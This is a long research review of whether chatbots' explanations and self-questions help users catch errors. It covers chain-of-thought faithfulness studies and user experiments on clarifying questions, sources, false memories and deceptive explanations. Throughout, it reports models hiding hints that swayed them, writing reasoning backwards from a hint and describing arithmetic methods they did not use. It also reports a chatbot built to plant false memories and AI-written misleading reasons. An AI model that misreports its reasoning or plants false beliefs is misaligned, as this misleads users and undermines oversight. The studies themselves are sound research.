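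They first repeated the usual result with three small models, and found that at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought failed to mention the hint. They then applied other tests to those chains. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model, so those answers had depended on the reasoning. Another method alters the model's parameters to make it unlearn a single reasoning step. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought that the method could test contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it. The two tests often disagreed about the same model.

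Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many accounts of each problem, to see whether any of them mentioned the hint. If n accounts led to the hinted answer and c of those mentioned the hint, the chance that at least one of k accounts mentions it is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 90% for one model at 16 accounts but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra accounts made little difference when the hint was a data tag or a visual mark.

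The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If only 10 of 100 accounts mention the hint, there is an 84% chance that at least one of 16 drawn from them does. A chatbot's user normally sees only one answer, which in this example would leave out the hint nine times out of ten. The result is more useful to a builder, whose system can generate 16 accounts without showing them to the user and turn any influence that one of them mentions into a question.

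A further analysis separated a hint's effect through the written reasoning from its effect by other routes. Some of the influence did pass through reasoning that never mentioned the hint. In the Rooney example, the run of As may have led the model to write that "outside the 18" isn't a soccer phrase, and that false statement may then have led it to answer "implausible". If so, the question "Is 'outside the 18' really not a soccer phrase?" would address a step the model used, but it wouldn't reveal the run of As behind it.

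### Predicting the model's other answers

If a model's account of its reasoning is faithful, reading it should help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. Researchers call this simulatability. To test it, an observer, either a person or another model, predicts the model's answers to altered inputs with and without the account. The improvement in accuracy measures how informative the account is.

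For the Rooney sentence, a researcher could swap the two options so that A means "plausible". An observer who believed the model's reasoning would expect the model to choose "implausible" again, now under B. If the model had picked A because of the pattern, it would pick A again and the prediction would fail. The same test works for a self-questioning explanation. An observer reads "Is 'outside the 18' really not a soccer phrase?", infers that the answer depended on this point, and predicts the model's next answer on that basis.

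Models can predict their own performance to some extent. Young cites work by Kadavath and others in which language models predicted whether they would answer a question correctly. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, acknowledges a study in which a model's own statements about which words had influenced its output did about as well as LIME. But Zaman and Srivastava point out that an account can correctly predict a model's answers to altered inputs and still leave out an important influence. For example, if the altered inputs all contain the same professor's opinion, an account that never mentions the professor can still predict every answer.

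### Comparing the account with the computation

The most direct test is to measure the model's internal activity and compare it with the text it produces. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method that identifies features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts) and traces how they affect one another.

To add 36 and 59, the model used parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and another worked out its last digit exactly. Together they gave 95. But when a user asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method that schools teach, adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such examples.

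Other accounts matched the computation. For example, when a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model's features included one for the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model's written steps described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that would lead to that answer. The same model can therefore give faithful and unfaithful accounts of similar-looking mathematics, and the text alone may not show whether an account is faithful.

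Researchers can also change a feature to check whether it affects the answer. Claude answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and replacing its features for Texas with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". This kind of test could support a self-questioning explanation that asked "Is Dallas in Texas?", because the answer depends on that step. It would not support one that asked "Did I carry the 1?" about 36 + 59, because the traced paths didn't include carrying.

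The method isn't practical for a working chatbot. In 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to understand the results for a prompt of tens of words, and captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Because the method can miss a calculation the model did perform, failing to find one is weaker evidence than finding one.

### A fluent diagnosis from an inaccurate model

A chatbot's criticism of itself can be specific without showing that it understands its own errors, as Lee (2026) found in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*. Six models read three short handwritten answers about happiness and had to match them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest writer's answer was the most formal, so a model that associated formal language with age would get it wrong. After most of the sessions, Lee revealed the true ages and asked the model what had led it to its choices.

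DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. It used "stereotype" or a related word in its explanations in 68 of 114 sessions, often to describe its own reasoning. But without added context, it had been right only 23% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing, and had stated an average confidence of 88%. Claude Fable 5, which was right 94% of the time, used such words in 18 of 96 sessions.

Having more mistakes to criticize can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate as DeepSeek V4 but used these words in only 2 of its 114 explanations. DeepSeek V4 also began 108 of its own explanations by thanking the user, which suggests that it had a habit of apologizing graciously.

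Lee concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgement. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a fluent diagnosis does not indicate a reliable model. DeepSeek V4's diagnosis that stereotypes caused its errors may have been correct, because the errors did follow that pattern. Each session started afresh, so the model had no chance to apply the diagnosis to the next one.

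The diagnosis also came after Lee had given the correct answer, while a self-questioning explanation has to raise the problem beforehand. In another condition, Lee told the models in advance to consider that writers may adapt their style to their audience, such as a student writing for a teacher. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%. DeepSeek V4 had mentioned stereotypes most after being given the correct answer, but this advance warning about one didn't measurably improve its accuracy.

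This test of judgement used only three texts on one topic, its count of words doesn't distinguish self-criticism from other uses of those words, and the signed originals have been lost.

### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar's paper makes the most general case against treating a model's account of itself as an explanation. Written out as steps, the argument is:

1. An explanation of how a model produced an output must have a real connection to the mechanism, such as the training data, the parameters or the internal activity. LIME has such a connection because it measures how a model responds to changes.
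2. When a user asks a model to explain its output, the model runs again and produces more text by predicting one token after another.
3. The model has no access to information about the mechanism while it writes this text.
4. So the text can't reflect the mechanism, and it isn't an explanation in the sense of the first step.

Sarkar argues that asking a model for an answer and an explanation together may improve the answer, but that the explanation still has no connection to the mechanism that produced it. Sarkar calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they are supposed to explain.

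The second step is true but proves little, since a model can predict its next words from its earlier internal states. The argument depends on the third step, which Sarkar introduces with an "if". That step holds for much of the mechanism, since a model can't look up which training documents shaped an answer or read its own parameters. But attention gives it access to internal states for earlier text, and the experiment with planted words shows that some of their content can reach its reports. The claim that models "cannot explain themselves" is therefore too strong. The evidence from hints and from mental arithmetic supports a weaker claim, that models often explain themselves wrongly and readers can't easily tell when.

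Sarkar argues that these texts can still be valuable. Users mostly need to decide whether an output is correct, what to do if it isn't, and whether to trust it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and an account of the model's internal activity would only confuse them. People also explain themselves well without mentioning neurons. A model's text can give arguments for and against an output and prompt the user to think about it, whether or not the text reflects how the model produced the output.

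This part of the argument doesn't depend on the disputed step, and it is the best case for self-questioning explanations that aren't presented as faithful. Sarkar cites Danry and colleagues' experiment as evidence that questions can help, but the experiment tested only well-aimed questions.

Sarkar proposes that, before a chatbot offers arguments about its answer, it should state that it can't explain its own behaviour. A builder whose chatbot offers questions could achieve much of this by heading them "Questions to check this argument" rather than "Why I might be wrong", which suggests that the model has examined how it reached the answer.

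### When an unfaithful question still works

Faithfulness matters less when the user can find the problem in the argument itself. Suppose a model outputs 652 + 185 = 737, followed by the question "Did you carry the 1 from the tens column?" If the model adds like Claude 3.5 Haiku, it never carries anything, so the question misrepresents how it made the mistake. But a user who carries the 1 will still get 837. The same is true of a proof the reader can check step by step, because its validity doesn't depend on how the model wrote it.

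The Rooney example is less straightforward because a user who knows soccer can answer the question about "outside the 18" and reject the conclusion, but this corrects only one answer. The run of As will also affect the next answer, and the model will give a different false reason for it. A user who relies on many answers needs to know about this pattern.

Unfaithfulness is most harmful when every stated reason is true. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to choose between two job applicants and mentions that a colleague prefers the first. The chatbot recommends the first applicant because of her experience, references and qualifications, all of which are real. If the colleague's opinion decided the matter, the chatbot will find nothing wrong by questioning those reasons. Asking "What are the second applicant's strengths?" could still help by bringing in evidence the answer left out. But the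 manager still wouldn't learn that what seemed to be a second opinion only repeated the colleague's.

A builder can look for this kind of influence without relying on the model's account of itself. The system runs the request several times with the suspected cue and several times without it, since answers also vary by chance, and compares the recommendations. Suppose the chatbot recommends the first applicant in 16 of 20 runs with the colleague's opinion and in 4 of 20 without it. It could then ask the manager, "My recommendation usually changes when I leave out your colleague's opinion. Do you want that opinion to count?" This question, like Fischer and colleagues' questions about patients, is based on a measurement. It accurately describes how the answer depends on one input, but not the internal steps that produced the answer.

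Reruns multiply the computation needed for an answer, and they can test only the cues somebody has thought to remove. An opinion in the user's message is easy to find and delete. But a preference the model acquired in training isn't in the prompt, so the system would have to vary the applicants' details, such as names or ages, and see which changes affect the recommendation.

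## When and in what form to put the question to the user

A builder who has a good question about an answer still has to decide when and how to present it. The question can appear before or after the answer, and beside the whole answer or at a single step. The system can ask one question or several, and can make replies optional or required. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from related designs, such as clarifying questions, interactive displays and chatbots that withhold help.

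### Clarifying questions before the answer

The best-documented effect of asking users questions before giving an answer is unwelcome. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people work through three everyday decisions each, such as renting a flat or buying a car. Each decision had three parts, each combining a fixed requirement with an unstated preference. For a smart lock, for example, one requirement was installation within a week, and the unstated preference was whether to fit the lock oneself. Half of the participants got an answer straight away. The others first answered clarifying questions about two of the three parts, then got an answer that followed the preferences they had given.

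The researchers built the answers from prepared paragraphs. Each participant saw three answers, of which one met every requirement and two broke one requirement each. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves might get a suitable lock that took two weeks to arrive, which was too long. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the mistake by comparing them with the answer.

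| | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers whose mistake the user named | 38% | 30% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. Acceptance rose by about as much for correct answers as for faulty ones, so the questions made people more accepting in general. Part of the increase was a real benefit, since requests for changes on grounds of taste fell from 19% of answers to 11%, presumably because the answers already suited the users.

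The harm was concentrated in the topics that the assistant had asked about. People who had answered clarifying questions accepted 60% of the answers with a mistake on one of those topics. They accepted 43% of the answers with a mistake on the remaining topic, which is close to the 39% for people who had answered no questions.

Zheng and colleagues explain this by grounding, the process by which people in a conversation establish that they understand each other well enough to continue. Once the assistant has asked about installation and used the reply, the user may feel that installation is settled. Participants who had answered questions did feel better understood (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9) and saw less need to double-check (5.1, compared with 5.7). Their trust in the assistant was not measurably higher. They were right that the assistant had understood their preference, but it could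 have done so and still missed the deadline.

A paragraph may also look right to users simply because it follows their choice. The experiment can't separate this explanation from grounding because the questions always led to a personalised answer. A later study could separate the two by personalising some answers from a form that people had filled in days earlier.

This is consistent with the MIT finding that questions helped people spot flawed arguments. Those questions made people judge an argument in front of them, while a clarifying question asks for a preference, which people can give without examining anything. Once users have answered "Will you fit the lock yourself?", they treat the matter as settled. "This lock takes two weeks to arrive. Does that meet your deadline?" prompts them to reconsider it. Zheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, following clarification with a question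 like the second one and having the system run extra checks on the parts it asked about, since users check those least.

### Making users think before they see the answer

A question that comes before the answer can also make people more careful. Cognitive forcing makes users work on a problem themselves before they see the AI's advice. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and others as evidence that this can reduce overreliance, though it often makes the system harder to use. Clarification also happens before the answer, so timing can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that cognitive forcing leaves users with their own judgement to compare with the advice.

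A chatbot could do this with the Equality Bill argument by first asking, "What would convince you that no law can bring about equality of opportunity?" A user who replies that many laws in many countries would have to fail can then more easily notice if the chatbot cites only one failed law.

Su and colleagues tested whether it matters that people think before getting AI help, or only that they wait for it. They had 398 people write an essay on the four-day working week. One group had no AI and another had an ordinary chatbot. In the third group, which used a design called Engage-to-Unlock, the chatbot only coached people until a language model judged that their draft contained a position and a claim supporting it. The chatbot then offered to write text for them. In the fourth group, the chatbot started offering to write after the delays recorded from the third group, whatever people had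 written. Everyone then judged, without help, eight AI-written passages about the same sources, four of which misreported the evidence or drew an unjustified conclusion from it.

The Engage-to-Unlock group sent the chatbot an average of 7.7 messages, compared with 5.4 in the delay group and 3.4 with the ordinary chatbot. Text copied from the AI made up 27% of their essays, compared with 47% with the ordinary chatbot. They spent longer writing and less time judging the passages, so their total time was about the same.

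The benefit for catching errors was modest. The Engage-to-Unlock group identified errors about as accurately as the delay group, but they were faster and better at telling which type of error they had found. Across all four groups, people recognised only 49% of the flawed passages as flawed. The Engage-to-Unlock group may have been faster because they had spent longer writing from the sources and so knew them better. The comparison with the delay group is also weaker because Su and colleagues recruited that group later, and a software fault kept the writing help from 14 of its 94 members.

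The experiment shows that delaying help does not reliably get users to think first. Of the 60 people in the delay group who received the writing help before they had finished, 16 still had an empty draft. A builder who wants users to think first should therefore check for some sign that they have.

When to put the question to the user may depend on how much time they have. Su and colleagues cite work by Zhi and others in which early access to a model supported critical thinking when people were short of time, but could impair it when they had enough. It also makes little sense to have users commit to a view before every answer, because someone who asks when Parliament passed an Act has no view to form.

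### Beside the whole answer or at a single step

After the answer has appeared, the builder can attach a question to the doubtful step or place it at the end. The closest evidence on this choice comes from a study of displays that asked no questions. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), 125 undergraduates checked worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Some saw plain text, and others saw one of three interactive versions: highlighted text shown one step at a time, a listing that looked like a computer program, or a diagram with the steps as connected boxes. All three interactive versions kept the problem and a summary of it next to the reasoning, and gave each quantity its own colour.

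| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Program listing | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The figures for judging solutions are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained a planted error. A student who marked every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, more than the average for any display. The interactive versions could therefore have raised these scores just by making students more suspicious.

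Suspicion can't explain how often students found the faulty step, because the solutions had between four and seven steps and a student who guessed would have been right only 14% to 25% of the time. The interactive displays probably did help students find errors, even though they included no questions. The three versions didn't differ significantly in how accurately students judged the solutions, so a builder needn't draw diagrams when highlighted text may do as well. Zhou and colleagues report the same test statistic for judging solutions, finding the step and time taken, which suggests a copying error and is a reason for caution about the analysis.

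These displays combined several features, including colours, summaries and buttons for moving between steps, so the study can't show which of them helped. All of these features reduce searching, and a question about a single step could reduce it further. One of the problems in the study asks for the area of a bathroom floor with ten 6-inch tiles along its width and twenty along its length. Suppose a solution wrongly gives the width as 6 feet. If the question is "Ten 6-inch tiles make 60 inches. Is that 6 feet?", the reader has to check only one conversion, whereas "Is this solution right?" requires checking every step.

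#### Suspicion without a target

Zheng and colleagues' data give another reason to be specific. At the end of their experiment, they explained each planted mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants had kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they reported noticing the mistake. When they had only suspected that something was wrong, they had kept it in 90% of cases, almost as often as when they had noticed nothing (92%).

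Some people may have misremembered what they noticed, since they answered after hearing about the mistake. But if the pattern is real, a general warning such as "Please check this answer carefully" achieves little even when people take it seriously, because it makes them uneasy without showing them what to correct.

#### Contradictions inside an answer

Many people miss flaws that are visible in the answer itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from an AI that was wrong half of the time. In one wrong answer, the AI said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half.

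Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People still agreed with the AI 70% of the time when its explanation refuted its answer, compared with 83% when a wrong answer came with a consistent explanation. The contradictions arose naturally, so the three questions may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

Kim and colleagues suggest detecting inconsistencies automatically and highlighting them. The chatbot can also ask a question that shows the user how to check the highlighted figures, such as "Is 213 million more than two-thirds of 430 million?" Inconsistencies are a good place for builders to start, because the system can find them and the user can confirm them without outside facts.

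### What to show with the question

Most questions do need outside facts, and then the user has to have a way of finding the answer. Kim and colleagues varied what accompanied the AI's answers:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

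When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what a builder wants. With both explanations and sources, people agreed with wrong answers almost as often as they did with neither. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so the result doesn't extend to chatbots that cite irrelevant or invented pages.

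Explanations also make users less likely to have questions of their own. After a correct answer with no explanation or sources, 71% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask. With an explanation, 28% did, and with both an explanation and sources, 13%. A chatbot that explains itself fluently therefore can't rely on users to raise doubts and has to raise them itself.

Links help only if people open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who had opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People spent about twice as long on a question when they opened a source, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so reading the source may not account for the whole difference in accuracy.

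Putting the evidence on the same screen seems to get more people to read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight public claims, with two evidence documents per claim that people could open without leaving the page. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim. They also had a different task, deciding whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, so convenience may not be the only reason.

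#### Explaining the AI's doubts

Warren and colleagues also tested an explanation that came close to self-questioning but used statements instead of questions. One group saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty that pointed out where passages in the evidence agreed or conflicted with the claim. A second group saw ordinary reasons for the verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage for the AI's certainty. When the verdict was wrong, the first group used it 32% of the time, the second 39% and the third 36%. The type of explanation had no significant effect on reliance.

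This result is discouraging for the idea that a list of doubts protects users. The explanations may have contributed, as some participants found them contradictory and confusing. One explanation, about whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as it took to build, listed one passage that raised the AI's certainty and two that lowered it, and left the reader to work out what followed. The evidence documents may also have reduced the differences between groups, since everyone could check the claims directly. In the group without a real explanation, people opened all the evidence 83% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% in the other two groups.

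A builder could instead have the chatbot ask the user about one conflict and open the relevant document at the right passage. For the Equality Bill, it could show the Equality Act's entry in an official list of laws and ask, "Did Britain repeal this?"

### Optional or compulsory

Many users will ignore an optional question, though they may not think they would. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI. Yet participants reported noticing the planted mistake in only 40% to 50% of faulty answers.

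Forcing people to engage can frustrate them and slow them down. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short paragraphs with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One replied only with Socratic questions. Another made people draft their own response before it replied, a third rejected any prompt shorter than 20 words, and a fourth hid its reply after 15 seconds. All six increased workload and frustration compared with an ordinary chatbot, and people took longer on average with each of them than when they wrote without AI.

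The Socratic chatbot almost doubled the time people took to write a paragraph, from 3.2 minutes to 6.1. But they remembered far more of what they had written, with an average recall score of 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for the ordinary chatbot, and they felt more strongly that the writing was their own. One participant found that its questions gave useful directions to think in. Another already knew what to argue and was frustrated to get more questions instead of supporting information. Chen and Gero didn't measure whether people caught more errors.

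To reach the 20-word minimum, one participant typed strings of repeated letters and another pasted in text that the model had written earlier. Users could similarly dismiss a compulsory question by typing "yes". A better check would require a reply that depends on reading the answer, such as selecting the sentence that supports the conclusion.

The 20-word minimum also frustrated participants more than writing a draft first, adding 7.6 points to the frustration rating compared with 2.3. They resented the minimum because they had to write more than they got back. This suggests that compulsory questions should direct users' effort to the problem they already care about and give them something worth the trouble. The spine specialists who saw Fischer and colleagues' questions had similar concerns about effort.

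Withholding the answer until the user replies is hard to justify for everyday requests. It makes more sense before an action that is difficult to undo, such as sending a payment, and when the system has found a specific problem.

### One question or several

None of these experiments varied the number of questions about an answer, so a builder has to reason about it. Suppose that each question has a one in three chance of being on target. If the chances were independent, three questions would include at least one on-target question this often:

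1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70

That is about double the chance with one question. But on average two of the three would be off target, and the user would have to work through all three without knowing which one mattered. The chances also aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands an argument will probably misunderstand it in all three questions.

Extra questions might also reduce scrutiny, as clarifying questions did. A user who has dealt with a question about the lock's installation may consider installation checked, even if the question was about the tools and the problem was the delivery date. Zheng and colleagues didn't test such questions, so this risk is only a plausible extension of their result.

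Showing one question is the safer default. The system can write several, choose the best one, and keep the rest behind a button for users who want them. An answer with two unrelated flaws needs two questions, but each can appear next to the step it concerns.

### Is the extra effort worth it?

Users' ratings are a poor guide to choosing between designs. People were more satisfied with the assistant that asked clarifying questions (5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9), although they checked its answers less. Zheng and colleagues also cite research in which people gave lower ratings to designs that reduced their overreliance. A company that chose a design based on customers' preferences could easily pick the one that lets more errors through.

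The time that questions take is easier to weigh. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user reads 100 answers, 20 of them unsound. Suppose also that each question takes 20 seconds to deal with and raises the user's chance of catching a flaw by 10 percentage points. If the chatbot questions every answer, the user spends about 33 minutes on questions and catches two more flaws, which is almost 17 minutes for each.

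A chatbot that questions only some of its answers does better. At the rates in the earlier example, it questions 12 of the unsound answers and 20 of the sound ones, and the user spends about 11 minutes to catch 1.2 more flaws on average, or roughly 9 minutes per flaw. That is time well spent on a medical dose or a contract, but not on a film recommendation. The user also gets no help with the eight unsound answers that the chatbot didn't question, so it may still be right to question everything where mistakes are very serious.

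These calculations depend most on how long the user takes to deal with a question. Doubling the 20 seconds doubles the time spent per flaw caught, which is a strong reason to ask about one step and supply the facts needed to check it.

### Choosing a design

For an ordinary chatbot, the evidence favours giving the answer first, then attaching one optional question to the step in doubt, with the relevant source or requirement next to it. The smart-lock assistant could still ask who will fit the lock, because the reply improves its recommendation. It would then check the delivery date against the deadline and, if they conflicted, put its question and the deadline next to the sentence giving the delivery date. A system that detects a conflict this plain should usually correct the recommendation itself. It needs to ask the user when it can't tell which date is wrong, or when the deadline might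 be flexible.

Some of these choices are better supported than others. The case for sources rests on a controlled comparison with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The case for a single step rests on displays that contained no questions, and on what people recalled noticing. The preference for one question rests mainly on arithmetic and the limits of people's patience.

It is unclear whether questions should be compulsory, because the experiments that forced people to engage either didn't measure error detection or found little improvement in it. It is also unclear whether asking for the user's own view first would help with everyday questions. Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, and people who see a question under every answer for a month may stop reading them.

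## How questions and follow-up replies can mislead

A user can think carefully about a chatbot's question and end up with a new false belief. The belief may come from a false detail in the question, an explanation that comes with it, or the conversation that follows.

### Questions that plant a false detail

The clearest evidence that a chatbot's questions can create false beliefs comes from a simulated police interview. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent film of an armed robbery. Most of them then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question was whether a security camera stood in front of the shop where the robbers had left their car. The robbers had come on foot, so either answer left the false detail about the car unchallenged.

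One group answered the questions on a written form, another answered them for a scripted chatbot, and a third for a GPT-4 chatbot that also commented on each reply. A fourth group got no questions. Everyone then took a memory test, and almost everyone took it again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people reported remembering:

| | Same day | A week later |
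|---|---:|---:|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the first day, people questioned by the GPT-4 chatbot had more than three times as many false memories as people who saw no questions. After a week the ratio was below two because the people who saw no questions were also misremembering more, perhaps because the first memory test had mentioned the false details. The 36.4% is an average of 1.82 details out of five, although Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as a share of users.

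The GPT-4 figure probably overstates the danger from a self-questioning explanation, because the researchers had instructed that chatbot to confirm the false details and contradict people who doubted them. No robber had a tattoo, but when one participant wasn't sure that any did, the chatbot replied that this answer didn't match the records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen one. The written form is a fairer comparison because it gave no replies, and its questions still doubled the rate of false memories.

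Unlike a witness, who can't watch the robbery again, a chatbot's user can reread the answer and look up the facts. The risk witnesses face therefore applies most to chatbot users when the question is about something only they can remember. If a chatbot asks "Did it get worse when the pain spread to your arm?" and the user never mentioned arm pain, the user may start to remember some.

A builder can find a planted detail by answering the question both ways and noting what stays true. In the robbery question, there is a car whether the answer is yes or no. In "If one bill failed, does it follow that no law could work?", a bill has failed under either answer. The system can check each of these details against its source or what the user wrote, and if a detail is unsupported, ask an open question instead, such as "How did the robbers arrive?" It also shouldn't tell users that their reply is right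 unless it has evidence for that.

### Convincing reasons for a wrong answer

A model that gives a wrong answer can usually give reasons for it too. Danry's later experiment, *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, measured how such reasons affect people, using 11,780 ratings that 589 participants gave to news headlines. Participants rated how true a headline was, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. About half saw only the verdict, and the others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. Many of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

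A wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Reasons for wrong verdicts also changed people's ratings more than reasons for correct verdicts did. The researchers hadn't originally planned that comparison, and the difference may partly arise because correct verdicts often confirm what people already think, which leaves their ratings less room to change.

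Some of the deceptive reasons were logically valid and others weren't. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American organisation that provides abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" for 2 April. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reproduces the AI's reason for calling this true: the organisation had announced a bus tour for a campaign with a different name. Even if the tour was real, it doesn't show that anyone announced the event.

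When the headline was false, people believed it 0.35 points less if the AI's reason was invalid than if it was valid. Some of them seem to have noticed without help that the reason didn't support the conclusion, so questions about logic could help more people notice. For example, a reader can answer "Does a bus tour show that there was an event called Abort-a-Palooza?" without knowing anything about the organisation. The experiment didn't test questions, so their benefit is an inference from this result and the MIT experiment of 2023.

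The validity of the AI's reason had a limited effect and made no significant difference when the headline was true and the AI called it false. Each of the 28 headlines also had only one deceptive reason, so the valid and invalid reasons may have differed in other ways.

A question about logic won't expose a false premise, as with the supposed repeal of the Equality Bill. One trivia statement in the earlier paper is that the black box in a plane is black, and the reason given is that it has matte black paint. The conclusion follows from the reason, but the reason is false because flight recorders are orange. The paper's table of examples has the two labels reversed, with this reason listed as honest and "painted bright orange" as deceptive. The results for headlines don't depend on this item, but it shows how easily even people looking for false arguments can miss one when its conclusion follows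 from its premise.

Builders also cannot assume that thoughtful or knowledgeable users will protect themselves. People who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking were not measurably more resistant. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more likely to believe it when the AI gave a reason.

A useful warning sign is a reason that could be just as true if the conclusion were false, like the bus tour. The system should then ask whether the reason supports the conclusion. If it does, the system should check whether the reason is true.

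### Reassurance from the mere presence of text

An explanation might also raise confidence regardless of what it contains. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but their judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rather than people.

The judges assessed a separate program's predictions of a household's weekly electricity use. They always saw the prediction and the data behind it, and sometimes also a fluent explanation by a language model. The explanations did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy in any of five experiments. Similar explanations had scored highly for plausibility and clarity, and Lukassen and colleagues call this mismatch the "Quality-Usefulness Gap".

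In one experiment, some judges got an explanation that belonged to a different week. Their confidence averaged 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for judges with the right explanation and 3.81 for those with none. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, regardless of its content. The evidence is weak because the differences are small, and the difference between the wrong explanation and none narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

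In their last and more worrying experiment, the researchers distorted the data so that the predictions became unreliable, for instance by making consumption in cold weeks look low. The judges flagged 30% of these predictions as unreliable without an explanation and only 15% with one. Explanations also reduced the share of normal predictions they flagged, from 5% to 2%, so the explanations made them more accepting in general. The explanations had described the distorted data as normal.

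People may react differently from models, and a question may affect them differently from an explanation, since it can raise doubt as well as settle it. But an easy question under a bad answer could reassure users in the same way. A sign of this would be users growing more confident when nobody has opened a source or redone a step. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual data before the explanation. A chatbot could similarly state what it has and hasn't checked: "Checked: the Equality Act is in force. Not checked: whether it reduced inequality."

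### Assistants that explain a wrong verdict on request

Explanations also made people more accepting when they could ask for them in conversation. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* ("XAI" stands for explainable AI), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Each person decided alone, saw the verdict of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and decided again. One group saw only the verdict. The others could also explore the reasons for it on a dashboard, in a chat with buttons, or by typing questions to a GPT-4 assistant.

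| Source of explanations | Adopted the AI's verdict when it was right and they had been wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with buttons | 60% | 23% |
| Chat with buttons and the user's own criteria | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chat | 48% | 11% |

When the AI wrongly disagreed with them, people with the GPT-4 assistant gave up a correct answer almost nine times out of ten. They spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for people without explanations, but were about as accurate overall as that group (63% and 62%). He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group after planning the study, and its result in the last column doesn't differ significantly from those of the other chats. The experiment is therefore better evidence against explanations on demand in general than against GPT-4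 in particular.

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have seen an explanation think they understand more than they do. The GPT-4 group fits this account because its members had the poorest understanding of which features the AI relied on. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) also warns that a model's fluent language could strengthen the illusion. Direct comparisons are still scarce, according to a review cited in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026).

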